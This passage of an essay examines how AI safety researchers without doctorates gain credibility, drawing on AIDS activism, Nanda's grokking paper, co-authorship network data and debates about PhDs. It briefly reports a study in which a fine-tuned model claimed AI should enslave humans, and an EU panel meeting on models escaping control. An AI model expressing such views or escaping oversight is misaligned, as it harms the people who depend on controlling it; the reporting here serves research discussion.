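The EU's panel can also hold hearings with people who aren't members, and the UN's can consult outside experts informally. Legislatures rely on hearings much more, and usually choose witnesses without any written standard of expertise.

In the United States Congress, the majority party's committee staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority can usually choose at least one. Staff want someone who can explain a subject in a few minutes, support a point their member wants to make, and come at short notice. A witness's current or former job can be enough to justify an invitation. Someone who has left a safety team at a large AI company can describe what happened there, which a professor with no inside experience can't. Federal courts, unlike Congress, have a legal test for expert witnesses, but knowledge, skill, experience or training can qualify someone who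 has no relevant degree.

House rules require witnesses who testify in a nongovernmental capacity to submit a CV with their written statement, so any member can ask about a missing degree. Members probably have most reason to ask when they dislike the testimony. Such a challenge reveals little about the witness's competence, but it can damage her credibility with people who have no other way to judge her.

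An invitation to testify is weaker evidence of expertise than a seat on a panel, whether or not the witness has a doctorate, because each party tends to invite people who agree with it. Legislators may also learn less about a witness's interests than the European Commission learns about its advisers. The House asks witnesses about federal contracts and grants and about money from foreign governments, but not about private grants. A researcher paid by donors worried about AI might never have to say so, although Goldman advised novices to look for this kind of stake.

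British parliamentary committees are easier for unknown researchers to approach because anyone may respond to their published calls for written evidence. A researcher with a good submission can reach legislators without an invitation, but the committee decides whom to question in person.

### How AIDS activists became experts

Medicine offers the best-documented case of outsiders gaining official standing. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Epstein (1995) studied American activists who had been trying since the mid-1980s to change how the government tested AIDS drugs. Most of the leading activists had begun as novices in science. By 1995, activists were full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw the development of these drugs, and they sat as representatives at the Food and Drug Administration's advisory meetings on whether to approve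 the drugs. Epstein identified four tactics that made researchers and officials take the activists seriously.

The activists learned the language of medical research. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for his group. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and understood none of it. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing. Researchers who saw her mohawk and seven earrings expected her to know nothing, but once she spoke, many reluctantly took her concerns seriously.

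Early mistakes did not disqualify them. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. He later called Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Richman was able to revise his opinion because they met repeatedly, whereas a researcher who gets a single anonymous review has no chance to change the reviewer's mind.

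AI safety researchers also use this tactic, and fellowships such as MATS teach it. But some researchers know the vocabulary of LessWrong better than that of the conferences and agencies they want to influence.

The activists also established themselves as representatives of people with AIDS. They could bring more than 1,000 demonstrators to an agency's headquarters, and they could influence whether patients cooperated with drug trials. Trials fail if patients don't enrol or don't follow the rules, so ignoring the people who seemed to speak for patients was risky. It is less clear whether the activists did speak for them. One activist later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

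AI safety researchers mostly can't use this tactic. Many study dangers that would affect everyone, so no group of victims has chosen them to speak for it, and any official can claim to represent the public equally well. Independent researchers also can't withhold anything that AI companies need. Organisations that test models have slightly more leverage, since governments and companies want their skills. People harmed by existing AI systems could speak with the authority that patients had, but alignment researchers don't always work on their concerns.

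The activists' third tactic was to combine moral arguments with arguments about method. Most people in the early trials were middle-class white men. Activists argued that denying others access to experimental drugs was unfair, and that results from such a narrow group might not hold for other patients. Researchers who defended uniform groups had to answer both points.

Safety researchers can argue in the same way for outside testing of AI models. The public bears part of the risk, so it is unfair for companies alone to judge how much risk is acceptable. A company that tests its own product also has a reason to be lenient, so its results are weaker evidence. An official who rejects the argument about fairness may still accept the argument about evidence.

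Finally, the activists took sides in disputes that already divided the experts. One of them, Terry Sutton, wanted to join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight, but the rules excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Researchers wanted patients without such complications because the data would be cleaner. Years earlier, Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale, had distinguished these "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones, which include a messier mix of ordinary patients. John James, a former computer programmer who edited an AIDS newsletter, took up the distinction. Activists could then present their complaint as one side of a recognised scientific debate, with professors and statisticians as allies.

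Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, have missed this opportunity. Citing the two predecessors that Schwarz found missing from their paper would have shown that the disagreement was older than LessWrong.

AI safety has relied more on people with strong credentials to make its case. *Breaking the expertise barrier*, a framework that draws on Epstein's work among other studies, calls this deploying established expertise. When Bengio tells governments that advanced AI may be dangerous, critics cannot easily dismiss him as unqualified. This gets the ideas a hearing but does less for the standing of the independent researchers who helped develop them.

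### What the activists won and what it cost

AIDS activists gained seats on hospital review boards, on companies' community advisory boards, and on a national board that the Clinton administration set up to oversee AIDS research. They published in scientific journals. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines at the same time. Their efforts also led to a new definition of AIDS that included conditions affecting women. But Epstein described their role as advisory and thought they had been more interested in taking part in science than in transforming it.

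His study can't show which tactic mattered most, because it follows one successful movement and doesn't compare it with a similar one that used the same tactics and failed. He also pointed to the movement's unusual advantages. Medicine is more open to outside influence than most sciences, and gay communities already had organisations, money, and members who were doctors and scientists. Most leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, much like the researchers they were trying to persuade. Learning the vocabulary may not have been enough for people without those advantages.

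Success also divided the movement. The leading activists became what one analyst called "lay experts", and the rest remained "lay lay" activists who had to trust them. Others resented the white men's easier access to officials, and worried that activists who worked with the agencies would come to serve the agencies' interests. These tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities. As it became clear that no cure was coming soon and that the benefits of existing drugs were disputed, some leading activists wanted reliable data and moved back towards the strict trial designs they had attacked. Critics in the movement called this conservatism. Epstein found little or no evidence that the insiders had been co-opted in any fundamental sense. Wanting better data about drugs they might take themselves was a good reason to change their view.

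An independent AI researcher who joins an official panel may face a similar separation from her peers. Members of the EU's panel sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can withhold documents that contain trade secrets. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which models had escaped control, a subject that forum readers would like to discuss. If confidential evidence changed a member's mind, she could tell her old colleagues that her view had changed but could not explain why.

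## Co-authorship, institutional posts and later degrees

Unlike the AIDS activists, who got onto committees as members of a movement, most AI safety researchers without doctorates gain standing individually. Some publish with someone academics already trust, some take a job at a well-known organisation, and some go back to university for a doctorate.

### Neel Nanda and the grokking paper

Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has only an undergraduate degree. Near the end of his mathematics course at Cambridge, he was choosing between finance and a master's. According to 80,000 Hours, which advised him, he instead spent a year on internships at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He then worked for a few months at Anthropic under Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and afterwards did independent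 research.

The best-known result of that period concerns grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples, fails on everything else, and much later suddenly starts to get new examples right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network. It lists Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers. The other two authors, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt, were at the University of California, Berkeley, where Steinhardt was a professor.

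They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest until about the 10,000th pass through the training data.

The trained network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113 at frequency k, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Trigonometry then gives the sine and cosine of the sum of two angles. For each candidate answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct. A single wave would score some wrong answers almost as highly, so the network adds waves at five frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

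Removing those five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network did with and without the five frequencies throughout training. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The general method had therefore been forming for a long time, and the jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

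This kind of research suits someone without an employer. The network is tiny, so studying it doesn't require access to a company's models, and the authors published their code, so readers can rerun the experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

ICLR chose the paper for a spotlight. Reviewing there is double-blind, so Steinhardt's name should have made no difference unless a reviewer looked the paper up. The Berkeley authors more likely helped by improving the paper itself. It opens with the question of why large models acquire abilities abruptly, cites Steinhardt's earlier work on that question, and only then turns to addition. A newcomer writing alone might have presented the same result as a clever solution to a toy problem. A published co-author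 whom arXiv already endorses can also upload the paper.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called a paper "a portable credential", because people who have time to see that the work is good don't care where its author wrote it. The published paper probably mattered less for his own first job at DeepMind than this suggests. He joined in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, and the paper dates from January 2023. DeepMind could already judge him on his internship there, and he had worked with Olah. The label "independent researcher" on the paper doesn't show that he had held four earlier posts.

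Nanda attributes most of his success to luck. Interpretability was tiny and growing fast when he entered it, so he quickly became one of its more experienced people. A few months after he joined DeepMind, the team's leader stepped down, and he ended up in the job.

### Philosophers as co-authors

Yudkowsky and Soares have both written with academic philosophers. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2014. Soares and Ben Levinstein wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus", which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. It defends functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares had set out in the paper that Schwarz refereed and another journal rejected.

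So a leading philosophy journal was willing to print the theory. The two papers had different texts, editors and referees, so we can't tell from them how much Levinstein's involvement mattered. But Schwarz had complained of omitted predecessors and inconsistent definitions, and a trained philosopher knows which rival theories a referee will expect to see discussed. Publication did not resolve Schwarz's deepest worry, since Levinstein and Soares still acknowledged that a complete version of the theory needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

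Yudkowsky's reputation seems to have changed less. Editors usually commission handbook chapters, so his chapter with Bostrom shows that Bostrom and the editors took him seriously, but not that sceptical referees did. Eight years after it appeared, Garfinkel still thought that some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky because he had no degree. Others treat him as an academic founder. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 conference paper by Roytburg and Miller, describes AI safety as originating with "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky".

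A respected co-author probably helps an unknown person more than it helps a famous one. Few academics had an opinion of Nanda in 2022, so a good paper with Berkeley authors could form their first impression. Yudkowsky's readers already had hundreds of blog posts to judge him by.

### A nonprofit author in Nature

In January 2026, *Nature* published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), whose first author works at a nonprofit. The researchers trained a language model further to write insecure code, and it also behaved alarmingly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans.

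Jan Betley is at Truthful AI in Berkeley, and the second author, Niels Warncke, is at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London. The other authors include one at Britain's AI Security Institute and researchers at five universities. The last author, Owain Evans, lists affiliations with both Truthful AI and UC Berkeley.

Publication in *Nature* brought the work to people who have no reason to read AI safety forums. Science Media Centre Spain, which collects expert reactions to new research for journalists, published a comment by Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid. He called the misalignment that resulted from the experiment surprisingly broad.

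The case shows that a leading journal can publish a paper with a nonprofit's name at the head of the author list. It doesn't show how the paper would have done without the universities. It also isn't evidence about doctorates, because *Nature* prints affiliations but not degrees. Betley and colleagues had also reported the phenomenon earlier, so other researchers had already had a chance to examine the result when the editors considered it.

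### Who writes with whom

A co-author's reputation helps a newcomer only among people who know the co-author, and those circles can be narrow. Roytburg and Miller measured these circles in AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies bias, fairness and accountability in existing systems.

They collected 102,329 papers from 12 machine-learning, language and ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 people, that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They scored each paper by dividing its safety keywords by all its matching keywords, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell in between. They then linked co-authors, leaving out people with a single paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse.

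Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same people. The two fields are therefore less connected than they would be by chance, but they are not completely separate.

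Very few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields, and the best-connected 5%, about 228 people, lay on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes the 88.1% figure to 5% of papers, but their results attribute it to 5% of authors. They conclude that the connection is fragile, since removing about 100 of the best-connected authors would break most of the central paths.

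The evidence for fragility is weaker than the evidence for clustering. With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of chains and the top 5% on 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific people write with many others. Removing 100 authors also had much the same effect on the shuffled network. More than half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record by keyword, so people who write about both subjects are fairly common, even if well-connected ones are rare.

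Roytburg and Miller did not record degrees or employers, so they can't say whether people without doctorates are at the edge of the network. They also left out preprints, and excluding authors with only one paper removed 78% of the people, including most newcomers. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. This suggests that writing with a safety professor will probably introduce a newcomer to other safety researchers, and much less often to the ethics researchers who may also review papers or advise governments.

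### Chris Olah and the value of a post

Chris Olah, whom Nanda worked under at Anthropic, has no degree. He left university to help defend an acquaintance against unfair criminal charges, according to *AI safety researcher career review*. He then studied machine learning independently and eventually got an internship at Google Brain, Google's AI laboratory.

In 2016 Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and two others. Roytburg and Miller credit that paper with turning philosophical worries about AI into a technical research agenda. Nanda and his co-authors said that their analysis of grokking was heavily inspired by the "circuits" approach, which Olah helped develop.

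Both Olah and Nanda entered well-known organisations as interns. A laboratory risks much less on an intern than on a permanent employee, and can watch the person work for some months before committing further. Internships therefore give someone without a degree a way to get the reference that a job usually requires. Another researcher without an undergraduate degree described a more direct route in the discussion of the essay *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. This person taught themselves machine learning, published papers with little mentorship and then joined OpenAI, but warned readers not to generalise from such an unusual case.

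A post changes what a researcher can do as well as how others see her. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his colleagues are much better placed than outsiders to get a safety technique into Google's products. They can work directly with the models, and they know which tests the product teams care about, some of which aren't public. An outsider has to produce evidence strong enough to persuade a company's safety team to do the remaining work.

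He advised outsiders to write to recent recruits and first authors, who have more time than team leaders. Because he gets more email than he can answer, he wants senders to put their most impressive facts first. These can be credentials, but he is more interested in a contribution to a useful software library or a good question about his research than in membership of a laboratory. He also acknowledged that a doctorate from a prestigious group makes people more willing to look at someone's work, and a degree counts most at that stage.

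Public bodies also hire people who have worked independently, as ARIA did with David Dalrymple. Several of the roughly 50 people Nanda has mentored now hold government or regulatory posts.

A company post, however, makes a researcher ineligible for the EU's scientific panel, is apparently why Collin Burns lost the American directorship, and does not satisfy a university's requirement for a doctorate.

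### Gleave's argument for a doctorate

Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, has a doctorate from Berkeley and thinks more people entering AI safety should get one. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) presents his argument, which Ortega and McGowan drafted from conversations with him.

His claim is about people who want to lead research. He doesn't think most people in AI safety need a doctorate. Someone who wants to run experiments well will learn faster as an engineer on a good team, and a doctorate is of limited use in communications or operations.

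A future research lead has to learn which ideas will work, and Gleave thinks the speed of feedback determines how fast she learns. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced adviser can often see within one meeting that it won't work. In five years, a person working alone might test about ten ideas, while a student who brings her adviser a new idea every week would get opinions on 250. An adviser's opinion is less reliable than a finished experiment, so the comparison overstates the doctorate's advantage. But the student also hears the adviser's reasons, and can learn to predict what several good researchers would say.

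Independent researchers usually have no mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are not enough. Working alone is also bad for motivation. Staff at companies and nonprofits do have managers, but they often carry out someone else's research plan, so they get little practice choosing problems. Doctoral students also have to learn to write for the wider machine-learning community, a skill Krueger had found lacking in safety researchers.

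He makes an exception for subjects where experiments give quick answers, and gives mechanistic interpretability, the kind of research in the grokking paper, as an example. Olah and Nanda both work in that field. Their success without doctorates is therefore what one would expect from Gleave's argument, and is little evidence of how people fare when they learn alone in slower subjects. A researcher studying how to control AI systems that don't exist yet, for example, may go years without learning whether an idea was any good.

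Gleave also lists drawbacks of doctorates. Supervision varies widely, many students have poor mental health, and students won't learn to judge whether a result matters for safety unless people in their programme care about the question. He would choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on the subject.

### What Gleave's critics said

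One commenter thought Gleave had missed the main objection to doctorates, that many teach bad methods, obscure writing and possessiveness about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job prepares a researcher better than a doctorate under an adviser who does poor work.

Gleave agreed about choosing an adviser carefully but not about the conclusion. He replied that even an ordinary programme trains its students to compare a new method with a simple baseline, repeat an experiment from several random starting points, and report how uncertain the result is. He said that AI safety work by people without a doctorate or a close mentor often lacks these things. This is his impression, and somebody could test it by counting confidence intervals in papers by both groups. A self-taught researcher can adopt all three habits once she knows that reviewers look for them.

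He also admitted that he couldn't separate the effect of a doctorate from the effect of admissions. Most people he had seen work under poor advisers became good researchers anyway, but universities had picked them for their promise. The same doubt applies to his observation that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates.

A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology challenged the central claim about training, estimating that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. The commenter also thought that most advisers were too stressed to train anybody. Gleave's 250 weekly ideas depend on an adviser with time and the freedom to propose things, and many students have neither.

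Others argued about whether companies now train researchers better. One was ready to bet that industry would produce many more alignment researchers than universities. Another doubted that Google's incentives suited training researchers from scratch, and pointed out that fellowships such as MATS are tiny compared with the university system. A third worried that the academics willing to supervise safety students keep leaving for companies. The researcher without an undergraduate degree supported the case for industry, reporting regular advice from a manager and many colleagues at OpenAI. For people whom a company wouldn't hire, the choice may be between a doctorate and working alone.

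### Short forecasts

Advanced AI may arrive during the years a doctorate takes. According to Gleave's essay, for example, someone who expects transformative AI within five years shouldn't spend five years training, but someone who expects it in ten would still have about five years to contribute.

A commenter objected that "within ten years" doesn't mean "in about ten years". If advanced AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, it could arrive in one year or in nine, and the commenter argued that research started now is worth something in every case. Someone else replied that research needn't be useful in every scenario, and that if a doctorate made a person's research three times as good, half as much time for research could still be enough.

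A simple calculation shows when each of them is right. Suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and that only safety research finished before it arrives counts. Let h be the number of years in which AI has a 50% chance of arriving. The chance of finishing a five-year doctorate before AI arrives is then 2^(−5/h), and over a long career the doctorate multiplies expected working time by the same factor. The doctorate is worthwhile if it multiplies the value of each later year by more than 2^(5/h). A student who does half as much useful safety research during the doctorate as she would have done outside it needs a smaller improvement.

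| Even chance of arrival within | Improvement needed if the doctorate produces no useful safety research | Improvement needed if it produces half as much as working directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 3.3 times |

A threefold improvement would justify a doctorate in the first two rows but not in the third. The right-hand column supports several commenters' point that how much a student gives up by doing a doctorate depends heavily on whether they can work on safety during it.

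Alex Lawsen, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), reached a similar figure from public forecasts. He found that a delay would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact, but he warned against taking any such forecast at face value. The calculation leaves out his further point that AI arriving soon would probably resemble today's largest models, which are harder to work on in academia than in a company. Short timelines therefore reduce the value of the training as well as the time left to use it.

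### Working first, and leaving early

Gleave and colleagues suggest working for a year or two as an engineer or research assistant before starting a doctorate, because companies teach engineering faster and a student who already has those skills can skip the apprenticeship stage. They warn that the low pay of a doctorate is harder to accept after a company salary than straight after a first degree. For an independent researcher who lives from one grant to the next, though, a doctorate guarantees several years of funding and some supervision.

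A doctorate also meets formal requirements that papers cannot, such as those for professorships and some public grants. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student says that a doctorate can still add credibility in AI governance.

The same writer began a doctorate on technical AI safety in Germany, having resolved to reassess the decision later and leave if it no longer seemed right. By then the writer was unhappy and unproductive, no longer believed the research would have any effect, and left. The essay gives several reasons why other students have the same experience. Academics rarely hear which problems are urgent inside companies, so they may spend years on one that isn't. Students lack the computing power for many experiments, and the writer regularly dropped ideas for that reason. Some get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in their topic, whereas Gleave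 describes steady feedback.

The writer says that leaving a doctorate turned out well and that many more students should do it. One reader objected that effective altruists shouldn't advise researchers to drop out. The reader argued that a doctorate is the easiest way to get research funding for someone who has none, and that students can attend fellowships and safety events during the degree.

Nanda thinks a doctorate is a place to learn, and that students should leave when a better opportunity comes. He persuaded Josh Engels, a doctoral student already doing excellent interpretability research, to leave a few years early and join his team, though he admitted to being biased about that decision. He also thinks a doctorate is often the better place to learn to set a new research agenda, because nobody stops a student from trying things.

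In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), Bilal Chughtai told applicants that a doctorate wouldn't lock them in for six years, but warned that leaving early may upset an adviser and harm the safety community's reputation. If safety students often leave, professors may become reluctant to take others, including self-taught researchers who may have no other route to a supervisor.

### People who tried and stopped

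Nanda, Olah and the researcher at OpenAI are known because they succeeded. Someone who worked alone for two years, ran out of money and went back to software engineering rarely writes an essay or gives an interview about it. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* calls independent research a "very risky path, in which most people struggle", but gives no figures.

Nanda's mentoring record is one of the few cases where we know how many people started. By 2025 he had supervised about 50 people, and about seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies. That understates how many did well, since others had gone into government, and some may have joined nonprofits or started doctorates. But he had picked these people from many applicants and supervised them himself, so a self-taught person with no mentor should expect worse odds.

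Of the 20,690 people who published on AI safety or ethics at the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, 16,126 appeared only once in six years. This is only a rough measure of how many gave up, because many published their first paper in 2025, moved to other subjects or now do research that their employer doesn't publish. Most of them probably have university or company posts, so the figure can't show whether people without doctorates give up more often.

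Funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving know whom they have paid to work independently, including those who never published anything, and could ask each researcher five years later what they are doing.
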